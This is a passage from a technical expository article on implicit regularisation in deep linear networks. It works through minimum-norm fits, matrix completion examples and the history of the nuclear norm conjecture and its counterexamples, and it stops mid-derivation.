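# Implicit regularisation by gradient descent in deep linear models, and how far it reaches beyond particular regions of parameter space

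## Deep linear networks and the problem of many solutions

Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others when all of them satisfy the training objective equally well. It matters because modern neural networks usually have far more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples. Such a network can fit its training data exactly in infinitely many ways, and these fits give different predictions for new inputs. Something other than the data therefore determines which fit training produces, and one candidate is gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train nearly all neural networks.

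*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights, trained on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR10, which fall into ten classes. The network labelled every training picture correctly and got 85.75% of the test pictures right. When it was trained on random labels instead, it again fitted the whole training set, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing would give. A model that flexible could also have fitted the true labels while mislabelling most other pictures, but training on the true labels produced a network that classified most of them correctly. An explicit penalty on large weights (weight decay) does not account for this result, since adding one raised test accuracy only to 86.03%.

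Networks of this kind are hard to analyse, so much of the theory concerns a simpler model, the deep linear network. It multiplies an input vector a by n weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function between them. Its output is Wa, where W = Wₙ···W₂W₁. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, W can be any matrix of the right shape, so the network can represent exactly the same functions as a single-layer linear network.

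Training starts from some choice of weights and lowers a loss ℓ(W), a number that measures how badly W fits the data. Gradient descent changes each weight by a small step against the slope of the loss. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps. If θ stands for all the weights together and φ(θ) = ℓ(Wₙ···W₁), it follows the differential equation

dθ/dt = −∇φ(θ).

Such a model has many solutions for two reasons. Doubling one layer and halving the next leaves W unchanged, so infinitely many weight settings compute the same function and therefore make the same predictions. With few data, infinitely many different matrices W also fit equally well, and the choice among them affects predictions.

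### Linear regression and the smallest fit

The basic result about implicit regularisation needs only one layer. Linear regression looks for a weight vector x with aᵢ·x = bᵢ for each of m training examples, where aᵢ is an input vector and bᵢ its target. When there are more weights than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many vectors satisfy all the equations. The squared loss and its gradient are

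ℓ(x) = ½ Σ (aᵢ·x − bᵢ)²

∇ℓ(x) = Σ (aᵢ·x − bᵢ) aᵢ.

The gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors. Every step therefore adds some combination of inputs to x, and training that begins at zero never leaves their span, the set of all such combinations. Suppose it converges to an exact fit x*, and let z be any other exact fit. Then aᵢ·(z − x*) = bᵢ − bᵢ = 0 for every i, which makes z − x* perpendicular to all the inputs and hence to x* itself. By Pythagoras,

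‖z‖² = ‖x*‖² + ‖z − x*‖²,

so z is longer than x*. Gradient descent from zero has found the exact fit of smallest Euclidean norm. The step sizes do not enter the argument, provided that training converges. It also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen example at a time, because each of those steps is a multiple of a single input.

Take one training example and two unknowns:

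x₁ + 2x₂ = 5.

The exact fits form a line in the plane. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so training from (0, 0) moves only along that direction. With step size 0.1, it reaches (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), halving the remaining error each time, and converges to (1, 2). This is the exact fit closest to the origin, at a distance of √5, or about 2.24.

If gradient descent starts at (1, 0) instead, it moves in the same direction, through (1.4, 0.8) and (1.6, 1.2) to (1.8, 1.6). This is also an exact fit, since 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, but its length is about 2.41. The two fits give different predictions for other inputs, such as (2, −1), where the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 2. The single training example gives no reason to favour either.

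The general rule behind both runs appears in Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, who solve the gradient flow exactly. From any starting point x(0) it converges to

x(∞) = A†b + (I − A†A) x(0),

where A is the matrix whose rows are the inputs, b is the vector of targets and A† is the pseudoinverse of A. The first term is the smallest exact fit. The second is the part of the starting point perpendicular to every input, which training leaves untouched. For the start (1, 0) that part is (0.8, −0.4), and adding it to (1, 2) gives (1.8, 1.6). Put geometrically, gradient flow ends at the exact fit closest to where it began. "Smallest norm" is the special case of a start at zero, or more generally of a start inside the span of the inputs. Even in the simplest model, then, the claim that gradient descent finds small solutions depends on the starting point.

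### One missing entry and three answers

The same question for matrices has more possible answers, because there are several reasonable ways to measure the size of a matrix. The standard setting is matrix sensing: find a matrix W given m linear measurements of it,

⟨Aᵢ, W⟩ = bᵢ,

where the brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up". In matrix completion each measurement reveals one entry of W. A familiar case is a table of film ratings in which most viewers have rated only a few films. With fewer independent measurements than entries, infinitely many matrices fit.

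A small instance is the 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, t), where t is the missing entry. Every value of t fits the three known entries exactly, so choosing one requires a further criterion.

The usual criteria depend on the matrix's singular values, the non-negative numbers that measure how strongly it stretches along each of its principal directions. For example, a 2-by-2 matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ 0 are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and the rank is the number of singular values that are not zero.

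Rank is sensitive to tiny changes in a matrix. A matrix with singular values 5 and 0.001 has rank 2, although it is almost indistinguishable from one of rank 1. *The Effective Rank*, by Roy and Vetterli, proposed a real-valued extension, defined as the exponential of the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The matrix above has an effective rank of about 1.002.

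For the missing entry, the Frobenius norm is √(9 + t²), which is smallest at t = 0. For the nuclear norm, use two facts about 2-by-2 matrices: the squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, 9 + t², and their product is the absolute value of the determinant, |t − 4|. Hence

(σ₁ + σ₂)² = 9 + t² + 2|t − 4|.

For t up to 4, the squared nuclear norm equals (t − 1)² + 16, which is smallest at t = 1. For larger t it equals (t + 1)², which is above 25. The smallest nuclear norm is therefore 4, at t = 1. The matrix has rank one only when its determinant is zero, which happens at t = 4, where the second row is twice the first.

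| Missing entry | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 and 1.56 | 3.00 | 4.12 | 2 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 3.16 | 4.00 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 5 and 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

The matrix of lowest rank has the largest norm of the three on both measures, so minimising norm is not the same as minimising rank. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits a set of measurements is computationally intractable in general, so people often minimise the nuclear norm as a stand-in for rank, which is a convex problem. The two problems have the same solution given enough suitable measurements, but the three known entries here are not enough.

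The Schatten-p quasi-norms connect the two goals. Each one sums the p-th powers of the singular values and takes the p-th root. This gives the Frobenius norm at p = 2 and the nuclear norm at p = 1, and the sum of powers approaches the rank as p falls to zero. At p = ½, the quasi-norm is already smallest when the missing entry is 4.

Gradient descent on the four entries themselves leaves the missing entry at its starting value, because that entry does not appear in the loss and its derivative is therefore zero. Starting from the zero matrix gives 0 for the missing entry, whereas a starting value of 3 would have stayed at 3. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) prove the general result that gradient descent from zero reaches the exact fit of smallest Frobenius norm. They use the span argument from linear regression, with the measurement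 matrices Aᵢ in place of the input vectors.

The argument for 0 fails with a second layer, even though the network can express the same matrices and the data are the same. If W = W₂W₁, the missing bottom-right entry is the second row of W₂ times the second column of W₁. The known bottom-left entry depends on the same row, and the known top-right entry depends on the same column, so fitting them also changes the missing entry. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that training from a very small initialisation finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which here would make the missing entry 1. Later work refuted the conjecture in general.

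### A simple function with a complicated loss

The missing entry shows why deep linear networks are worth studying: their extra layers change the training, even though they add nothing to what the model can compute. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) treats these networks as a surrogate for practical deep learning because they can represent only linear functions, yet their loss is a non-convex function of the weights.

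The smallest example appears in Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*. Each of two layers has a single weight, v and w, and the network must turn the input 1 into the output 1. The loss is

φ(v, w) = ½(1 − vw)².

The loss is a parabola as a function of the product vw, but it is not convex as a function of the two weights. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, while their midpoint (0, 0) has loss ½. If the loss were convex, its value at the midpoint could not exceed its value at both ends. The exact fits are the points on the two branches of the curve vw = 1.

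The gradient is zero at the origin, but the origin is a saddle point: for small ε, moving to (ε, ε) lowers the loss and moving to (ε, −ε) raises it. Training that starts exactly at the origin never leaves it, so a two-layer network has to start near zero, although linear regression can safely start at zero.

Cohen and Razin's proof of non-convexity for any depth uses the same point, the origin, where all the layers are zero. Changing any one layer there leaves the product at zero, so the gradient vanishes. A convex function has a global minimum wherever its gradient is zero. Unless the zero matrix is the best fit, the origin is not a global minimum, so the loss cannot be convex. With three or more layers, the second derivatives also vanish at the origin, which makes the saddle flatter than with two.

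For squared loss and hidden layers at least as wide as the output, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) describes a loss landscape with infinitely many global minima and infinitely many saddle points, but no inferior local minima where training could get trapped. It is therefore usually easy to explain why training finds a good fit, and the open question is which one it finds. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) defends deep linear networks as a solvable case that keeps many hallmark behaviours of deep learning. But because they have no nonlinear functions between their layers, these networks can learn only linear maps, and extending a result about them to other networks requires a separate argument or experiment.

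### Start, path and end

Statements about implicit regularisation hold on some region of parameter space, which is a set of weight settings. A region can restrict where training starts, what path it takes or where it ends. The two-weight network is small enough to show how these restrictions differ.

Under gradient flow, v² − w² never changes, because its rate of change is 2vw(1 − vw) − 2vw(1 − vw) = 0. Each run therefore stays on one curve, fixed by its starting point. From (0.1, 0.1), the two weights remain equal and training ends at (1, 1). From (2, 0), v² − w² stays at 4 and training ends near (2.06, 0.49). Both runs learn the same function with different weights. From (1, −1), the weights shrink towards the origin and the run ends at the saddle there, where the loss is ½ and the model does not fit the data.

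A claim about the start of training might require all the weights to be small. This requirement concerns the weights rather than the function they compute, which matters because the settings (2, 0) and (0, 0) both compute the zero function, but training leaves the first at once and never leaves the second. A claim about the path might require v² = w² throughout, which is the case of balanced weights with one weight per layer. For matrices, balance means that each neighbouring pair of layers satisfies Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ. Gradient flow preserves this condition exactly, so weights that start balanced stay balanced along the whole path. Ordinary gradient descent preserves it only if it holds exactly at the start and the weights are single numbers, as here. In the two-weight example, a step of size η taken when the error is e multiplies v² − w² by 1 − η²e², so any imbalance slowly changes.

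Other claims concern only the end of training. One might prove that every exact fit with some property, such as lying in a flat part of the loss landscape, has small norm or low rank. Such a theorem holds wherever training began, but it is useful only with a second argument that training reaches a fit with that property. In linear regression, we can prove both that the starting point determines the path of training and that the path determines the final solution. With several layers, a proof often establishes one step and assumes the next.

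### What a universal principle would have to deliver

Ideally, a theory would identify a single function R such that training always ends at the exact fit with the smallest R. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes this ideal, and linear regression attains it with R(x) = ‖x − x(0)‖. R must be fixed before the outcome is known and must work across many data sets, because the result of any single run minimises some function, such as the distance to that result.

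The preference for simple solutions would also have to hold in the regions that real training runs pass through, which is a stronger requirement than holding in the limit of vanishing weights and infinitely small steps. If gradient descent causes this preference, it should weaken or disappear when another procedure finds the exact fit. Otherwise, gradient descent may find simple solutions only because most of the model's exact fits are simple.

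The link from a small R to good predictions has been partly established for linear regression. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) bounds the error of the smallest-norm fit on the next data point, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples. But the norm is a poor guide to prediction error when the representation of the data changes. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports the smallest-norm fit for two representations of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On raw pixels, the norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to about 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Norms measured on different features are not strictly comparable, so the smallest fit may still be a sensible choice for one fixed set of features. The result does count against the norm as a general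 explanation of why one trained model predicts better than another.

*Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that, for a given problem, low complexity can be sufficient for good predictions but is not necessary, because a learning algorithm may return a complicated function that happens to be right. Finding that a successful network has low rank therefore does not show that low rank made it successful.

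The missing matrix entry illustrates the reason. If the second row of the table is twice the first, 4 is the correct answer and a preference for low rank finds it. If the true entry is 0, the same preference gives an error of 4. No rule that depends only on W can be right in both cases. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) proves something much stronger for stochastic gradient descent on convex problems, a simpler setting than any two-layer network. It constructs problems in which no regulariser chosen independently of the data distribution accounts for how well the method predicts, and another that rules out a broad class of regularisers that do depend on the distribution. These are worst cases designed for the proof, so a bias towards small norm or low rank may still help on the kinds of data people usually have. If it does, the explanation must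 also describe those data.

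## Does gradient descent find the solution of smallest norm?

The nuclear norm conjecture would extend the smallest-norm result for linear regression to two-layer networks. Gunasekar and colleagues supported it in 2017 with a partial proof and many experiments. Whether the later counterexamples refute it depends on its exact wording.

### The exact statement

The conjecture concerns matrix sensing with a symmetric two-layer model, W = UUᵀ, where U is an n×n matrix. Every such W is positive semidefinite, meaning it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Its singular values are therefore its eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm equals its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Because U is square, the model can represent every n×n positive semidefinite matrix, so it does not force W to have low rank.

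Training starts at W(0) = αW₀, where W₀ is a fixed full-rank matrix and α > 0 sets the initialisation scale. Let W∞(α) be the limit of gradient flow as time goes to infinity, and let Ŵ be the limit of W∞(α) as α goes to zero. The conjecture is that if Ŵ exists and satisfies all the measurements, then no positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies them has a smaller nuclear norm.

The limit t → ∞ must be taken before α → 0, because the origin is a saddle point and shrinking α at any fixed time gives only the zero matrix. The full-rank initialisation matters because gradient flow on this model never changes the rank of W in finite time. A rank-one initialisation could only lead to solutions of rank one or zero, and their low rank would then come from the initialisation.

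Gunasekar and colleagues argued that the same conclusion would hold for ordinary two-layer networks, W = W₂W₁, because W can be written as an off-diagonal block of a larger positive semidefinite matrix.

### The evidence in 2017

The main experiments used 300 random linear measurements of a hidden 50×50 matrix of rank 2. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 independent entries, so many matrices fit the measurements. Gradient descent on a full 50×50 factor U, with small steps and a start close to zero, still reconstructed the hidden matrix well. When U started at the smallest Frobenius norm tested, 10⁻⁴, the nuclear norm of the solution was almost the smallest possible. Gradient descent on the entries of W itself fitted the measurements equally well but reconstructed the matrix poorly. With only 25 measurements, too few for any method to recover the hidden matrix, training on the factor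 still tended to produce solutions of low nuclear norm.

In a second test, Gunasekar and colleagues covered nearly every small problem of one type. They took the 15 valid ways of observing four entries of a symmetric 3×3 matrix and filled each with every combination of ten values between −1 and 1. This gave 150,000 problems, and they dropped those with no positive semidefinite solution. When gradient descent started at norm 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, most runs ended close to the smallest nuclear norm, and numerical error could account for the largest deviations. The agreement was worse when it started at norm 1.

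The test on real data was less clear. MovieLens 100k contains about 100,000 ratings that 943 users gave to 1,682 films.

| Solution | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on two factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on W directly | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Two-factor training came within 6% of the smallest norm, far closer than direct training did. But it also predicted the held-out ratings better than the smallest-norm solution did, so it was apparently not just minimising the norm imperfectly. Some simulated problems showed a similar gap in nuclear norm. Gunasekar and colleagues suggested that the initialisation might not have been small enough, that the numerical method might be at fault, or that the conjecture might need weakening.

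### The proof for commuting measurements

Two matrices A and B commute if AB = BA. Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture when all the measurement matrices commute and training starts at a multiple of the identity matrix, W(0) = αI.

Write eᵢ for the current error on measurement i, that is, eᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, W⟩ − bᵢ, and let G = Σ eᵢAᵢ. Up to a constant that only changes the speed, gradient flow moves the factor by dU/dt = −GU. The product rule then gives

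dW/dt = −GW − WG.

Now let S(t) be minus the integral of G from time zero to t. S is always a weighted sum of the measurement matrices. If those matrices commute, the equation has the solution

W(t) = exp(S) W(0) exp(S),

where the exponential of a symmetric matrix keeps its eigenvectors and exponentiates its eigenvalues.

As an example of this formula, suppose W is diagonal with entries w₁ and w₂, and the only measurement is 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The formula gives w₁ = αe⁴ˢ and w₂ = αe²ˢ for some number s. When α is tiny, s must be large for these entries to fit the measurement, which makes w₁ much larger than w₂. The solution is about (0.951, 0.098) for α = 0.01 and (0.995, 0.010) for α = 0.0001. As α approaches zero, the solution approaches (1, 0), whose trace of 1 is the smallest of any non-negative solution. Gradient descent on w₁ and w₂ directly, starting from zero, would end at (0.8, 0.4),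 where the trace is 1.2.

In the general case, commuting symmetric matrices share a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Let μₖ be the eigenvalue of S along the k-th of them, and let β = ½ log(1/α), which grows without limit as α shrinks. The matching eigenvalue of W is

wₖ = α exp(2μₖ) = exp(2β(μₖ/β − 1)).

If wₖ has a positive limit, then μₖ/β must tend to 1, because otherwise the growing factor β would drive wₖ to zero or infinity. If wₖ tends to zero, then μₖ/β must eventually be below 1. Setting D = S/β therefore gives, in the limit, a weighted sum Σ νᵢAᵢ of the measurement matrices whose eigenvalues are all at most 1, and exactly 1 for each eigenvector on which Ŵ has a positive eigenvalue.

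These are the optimality conditions for the smallest nuclear norm. To see why they suffice, let Z be any positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies the measurements. Then

trace(Z) ≥ ⟨D, Z⟩ = Σ νᵢbᵢ = ⟨D, Ŵ⟩ = trace(Ŵ).

The inequality holds because the eigenvalues of D are at most 1. The next two steps hold because Z and Ŵ give the same measurements, and the last step holds because D acts as the identity on the range of Ŵ. So no exact fit has a smaller trace than Ŵ. In the example above, D is half the measurement matrix, with eigenvalues 1 and ½, and the bound is ½ × 2 = 1.

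This argument hardly depends on the errors eᵢ. It needs only that S is a weighted sum of the measurement matrices, so it also covers training that uses only some of the measurements at each step. But it requires infinitely small steps, because the matrices exp(S)W(0)exp(S) form a curved surface and a finite step leaves it. In linear regression, the span of the inputs is flat, so finite steps stay within it.

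### Where the proof breaks

The formula for W(t) assumes that the derivative of exp(S) is dS/dt times exp(S). For matrices, this requires S and dS/dt to commute. If they don't, the solution is a product of many small exponentials in the order training applies them. These can't be merged into a single exponential by adding their exponents, because exp(A)exp(B) generally differs from exp(A + B).

The order of the steps can affect where W ends up. Suppose training moves W a short way using A, then B, then −A, then −B. If A and B commute, W returns to where it started. Otherwise it ends up slightly displaced in a direction set by AB − BA, which need not be a combination of the measurement matrices. Even with only two measurements, enough of these loops can usually bring W close to any positive semidefinite matrix. A proof then can't rely on the matrix D and has to use the particular errors that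 training produces.

Gunasekar and colleagues expected those errors to change too smoothly for such loops to matter, at least as the starting point shrinks to zero, and their numerical tests supported this. But the argument depends mostly on this assumption in matrix completion, where measurements often don't commute. For example, the measurement that reveals the top-left entry of a symmetric matrix doesn't commute with the one that reveals its neighbour in the same row. Chou and colleagues say that fully connected linear networks are harder to analyse than networks with diagonal layers partly because matrix multiplication isn't commutative. For diagonal layers, the corresponding result concerns the sum of absolute values.

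### More layers, the same theorem

If two layers minimise the nuclear norm, more layers might minimise something closer to rank, such as a Schatten-p quasi-norm with p below 1. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found that the proof does not support this guess. They extended it to networks of any depth N ≥ 3 in which the measurement matrices commute and every layer starts at αI. The eigenvalues of the product matrix then take the form

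wₖ = αᴺ (1 − dₖ)^(−N/(N−2)),

where dₖ is again an eigenvalue of a weighted sum of the measurement matrices. A power has replaced the exponential, but the rest of the argument is the same. Every dₖ is below 1, and if wₖ remains positive as α goes to zero, dₖ must tend to 1. These are the same optimality conditions as before, so the limit again has the smallest nuclear norm.

A 3×3 example rules out the Schatten quasi-norms as the quantity that gradient descent minimises. The measurements require W₁₁ = W₂₂ and W₁₁ = W₃₃ + 1. The smallest possible trace is 2, and deep training reaches the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0. Putting a number ε between 0 and 1 in positions (1, 2) and (2, 1), which the measurements do not constrain, changes the non-zero eigenvalues to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. Their sum is still 2, but the sum of their square roots falls, to 1.93 at ε = 0.5, so the trained solution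 is not even a local minimum of the Schatten-½ quasi-norm. At ε = 1 the matrix still satisfies the measurements and has rank one, whereas training from a multiple of the identity returns a matrix of rank two, so the example also counts against the idea that gradient descent always minimises rank.

This theorem suggests that depth should make no difference. Arora and colleagues tested this by completing random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 from varying numbers of entries. They trained networks of depth 2, 3 and 4 with hidden layers of width 100, so that the architecture did not limit rank, and compared the results with the exact fit that has the smallest nuclear norm.

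All the methods recovered the hidden matrix when many of its entries were observed. When few were observed, the trained networks' solutions had a higher nuclear norm than the smallest-norm solution, but a lower effective rank and a smaller reconstruction error. These differences were larger at depth 3 than at depth 2, and depths 3 and 4 were indistinguishable.

Insufficiently small initialisation does not explain the gap. Training used an initial standard deviation of 10⁻³, and dividing it by 2 and by 4 made no visible difference at depth 3 and strengthened the preference for low rank at depth 2. If the conjecture were right, smaller initialisations should have brought the solutions closer to the smallest nuclear norm.

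These experiments weaken the case for extending the theorem but do not contradict it, because the measurements in matrix completion do not generally commute. The proof for commuting measurements was the main theoretical reason to believe the general conjecture, but the same proof applied to deeper networks gives a prediction that fails once the measurements stop commuting. Arora and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments had looked favourable because many of them had enough measurements for the smallest-norm and lowest-rank solutions to be the same matrix. Gaps appeared in the experiments with fewer measurements. They also conjectured that no single norm or quasi-norm describes what training minimises.

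### Three entries that drive every norm to infinity

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) proved the second conjecture with a 2×2 matrix. Its observed entries are 1 in the top-right and bottom-left corners and 0 in the bottom-right. The top-left entry, x, is missing.

Every exact fit has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1, so its two singular values multiply to 1. Since their squares add up to x² + 2, the nuclear norm is √(x² + 4). As x grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks towards zero.

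| Missing entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.00 |

All the exact fits have rank 2, but they come arbitrarily close to rank one as x goes to infinity in either direction. Every Schatten norm and quasi-norm is smallest at x = 0, and minimising any other norm also keeps x within a bounded range. A preference for small norm therefore conflicts with a preference for low rank.

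The proof uses the sign of the determinant. Under gradient flow with balanced layers, a singular value of the product matrix slows down so much near zero that it cannot reach zero in finite time (the next section derives this growth law). The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the singular values, so the determinant cannot reach zero or change sign either. A product matrix that starts with a positive determinant therefore keeps one throughout training, but every exact fit has a determinant of −1.

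Training can then lower the loss only by making x large. If the loss is ℓ, no observed entry can be wrong by more than δ = √(2ℓ). When δ is below 1, the two entries that should be 1 are at least 1 − δ, and the entry that should be 0 has size at most δ. A positive determinant means that x times the bottom-right entry exceeds the product of the other two, so

|x| > (1 − δ)²/δ.

At δ = 0.1 the missing entry x must exceed 8.1 in absolute value, and at δ = 0.01 it must exceed 98. Razin and Cohen proved that, for every depth of two or more, as the loss goes to zero, x and every norm and quasi-norm of the product matrix go to infinity, while the matrix's effective rank falls towards 1.

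The result covers half of all random starts. If the entries of a random matrix are independent and their distributions are symmetric about zero, flipping the signs in one row changes the sign of the determinant without changing the probabilities. The determinant is therefore positive with probability ½. A product of independent layers also has a positive determinant with probability ½ if at least one of the layers does. Starting closer to the origin does not change this probability, because multiplying a 2×2 matrix by α multiplies its determinant by α², which leaves the sign the same. The region where the theorem holds is therefore defined by the sign of the determinant and extends right up to the origin.

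The argument depends on balance, as the two-weight network of the previous section shows. Its product vw plays the role of the determinant. From the balanced start (1, −1), the product stays negative and the run ends at the saddle. From the unbalanced start (2, −0.1), the second weight passes through zero and training reaches an exact fit. Layers with small random weights are only approximately balanced. Razin and Cohen extended part of the theory to that case and ran experiments with both balanced and unbalanced starts. In every run the missing entry grew as the loss fell, although it eventually left the predicted curve and grew less strongly. The growth was more pronounced with greater depth, smaller initial weights and smaller steps.

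The observed entries need not include a zero. If the bottom-right entry is 0.01 instead, a run that starts with a positive determinant and reaches an exact fit must end with 0.01x − 1 ≥ 0, so x is at least 100. The smallest nuclear norm such a run can reach is 100.01, while the smallest among all exact fits is 2, at x = 0.01. The same reasoning applies to the earlier example with rows (1, 2) and (2, t), whose determinant is t − 4. A balanced start with a positive determinant can only lead to exact fits with t ≥ 4, so it cannot reach the solution of smallest nuclear norm, at t = 1.

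Razin and Cohen acknowledge that their theorem does not formally contradict the 2017 conjecture. The conjecture applies only when training has a finite limit that fits the data, and here x has no finite limit. Their proof that the loss reaches zero also covers only depth 2 with a start at a multiple of the identity, and they relied on experiments for the other cases. The theorem does rule out the broader idea that the implicit regularisation can always be described as minimising a norm, but training might still minimise a function that is not a norm, such as rank or effective rank. Razin concludes in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) that norms cannot capture the implicit regularisation in matrix factorisation and that minimising rank may be a more useful description.

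### A counterexample with a finite limit

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) gave the formal refutation in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. They used a symmetric 4×4 matrix in which the entry at (1, 3) is 1 and the entries at (1, 4) and (2, 3) are both R, for some R > 1. The mirror-image entries have the same values, and all other entries, including the whole diagonal, are missing.

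The smallest nuclear norm is 4R. The nuclear norm of a positive semidefinite matrix is its trace, and its entries satisfy Wᵢᵢ + Wⱼⱼ ≥ 2Wᵢⱼ. So W₁₁ + W₄₄ ≥ 2R and W₂₂ + W₃₃ ≥ 2R, and the trace is at least 4R. The matrix with rows (R, 1, 1, R), (1, R, R, 1), (1, R, R, 1) and (R, 1, 1, R) attains this value and has rank 2.

The rank-one matrix vvᵀ, with v = (1, R, 1, R), is also an exact fit. Its nuclear norm equals its trace, 1 + R² + 1 + R² = 2R² + 2. At R = 100 this is 20,002, compared with 400 for the other solution, yet gradient flow finds the rank-one solution as the initialisation approaches zero.

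The reason lies in the first moments of training. Near zero, the errors are almost constant and the factor follows the linear equation dU/dt = MU, where M contains the observed entries and has zeros elsewhere. The direction with the largest eigenvalue of M grows fastest, and in the limit of a vanishing start it dominates completely. By the symmetry of the problem, that direction has the form (x, y, x, y). A run that begins exactly along it keeps this form and moves down the loss

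½(x² − 1)² + (xy − R)².

The gradient of this function is zero only at the origin, (1, R) and (−1, −R). Li and colleagues showed that the path stays bounded. It cannot return to the origin, because the loss has fallen below its value there, so it must end at one of the other two points. Both give the same matrix, vvᵀ. A more general theorem on learning one rank at a time extends this result to full-rank starts. The double limit exists and fits the data exactly, so every condition of the conjecture holds, but its conclusion is false. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, also describes the universal nuclear norm conjecture as false in full generality.

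The large numbers at R = 100 are limiting values, and an ordinary run would probably not come near them. The two largest eigenvalues of M are about 100.5 and 99.5, so the leading direction grows only slightly faster than the next. If training starts at αI, the second part of W has reached roughly α^0.01 by the time the leading part reaches size one. That is still about 0.7 for α = 10⁻¹⁶, and getting it down to 0.01 would require α to be around 10⁻²⁰⁰. This estimate covers only early training, but it suggests that the contrast between 400 and 20,002 would be very hard to see on a computer. With R = 2 the eigenvalues are 2.56 and 1.56, so the two directions separate quickly, but the nuclear norms are only 8 and 10.

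Results on more ordinary data support the same conclusion, however. Li and colleagues tested a random 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with about a quarter of its entries observed, and found that gradient descent from a small initialisation predicted the missing entries better than the smallest-norm solution did.

### Where the smallest norm is still the right answer

The theorems for commuting measurements hold at every depth when gradient descent starts at a multiple of the identity. Measurements rarely commute in practice, so the commuting case is mainly useful because it is solvable.

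The conjecture also holds in many problems with plenty of data, where the data leave little choice between solutions. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, proved that minimising the nuclear norm recovers most n×n matrices of rank r exactly, with very high probability, from about n^1.2 · r · log n randomly chosen entries, provided the rank is not too large. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, reduced the requirement to nr times a power of log n. They also showed that no method can succeed on random matrices with fewer than about nr log n entries, so minimising the nuclear norm requires close to the fewest entries possible.

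Above that threshold, minimising the nuclear norm and minimising the rank give the same matrix. An earlier theorem on matrix sensing confirmed the conjecture when the measurements nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Arora and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only problems where the two solutions coincide, so it cannot show whether gradient descent is biased towards small nuclear norm or low rank. For a closely related problem, Razin and Cohen cite a proof that only one positive semidefinite matrix fits the measurements, so the conjecture is trivially true there.

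With less data, whether gradient descent finds the solution of smallest norm can depend on the pattern of observed entries. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, trained two-layer networks from small random initial weights on three 3×3 problems, each with one more known entry than the last.

| Known entries, row by row | Smallest nuclear norm? | Lowest rank? |
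|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, ?), (3, ?, ?), (?, ?, 5) | No | No |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Yes | No |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (6, ?, 5) | No | Yes |

In the first problem, the known entries form separate blocks, one of which has a gap, and training minimised neither rank nor nuclear norm. In the second, they form two separate blocks with no gaps, and training found a solution with the smallest nuclear norm, as Bai and colleagues also proved for patterns of this kind. In the third, one can get from any known entry to any other by moving along rows and columns through known entries, and training found a solution of the lowest possible rank.

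## Why large singular values grow first

No norm explains the low rank that trained deep linear networks often reach. Another approach is to track the singular values of the product matrix during training, rather than look for a quantity that the final solution minimises. With two or more layers, gradient flow changes large singular values faster than small ones. When the initial weights are small, the product matrix can therefore stay close to low rank for much of training.

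### What gradient flow cannot change

Take two layers, W = W₂W₁, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. By the chain rule, gradient flow moves the layers according to

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG

dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ.

Multiplying the first equation by W₁ᵀ on the right and the second by W₂ᵀ on the left makes both right-hand sides equal to −W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ. Hence

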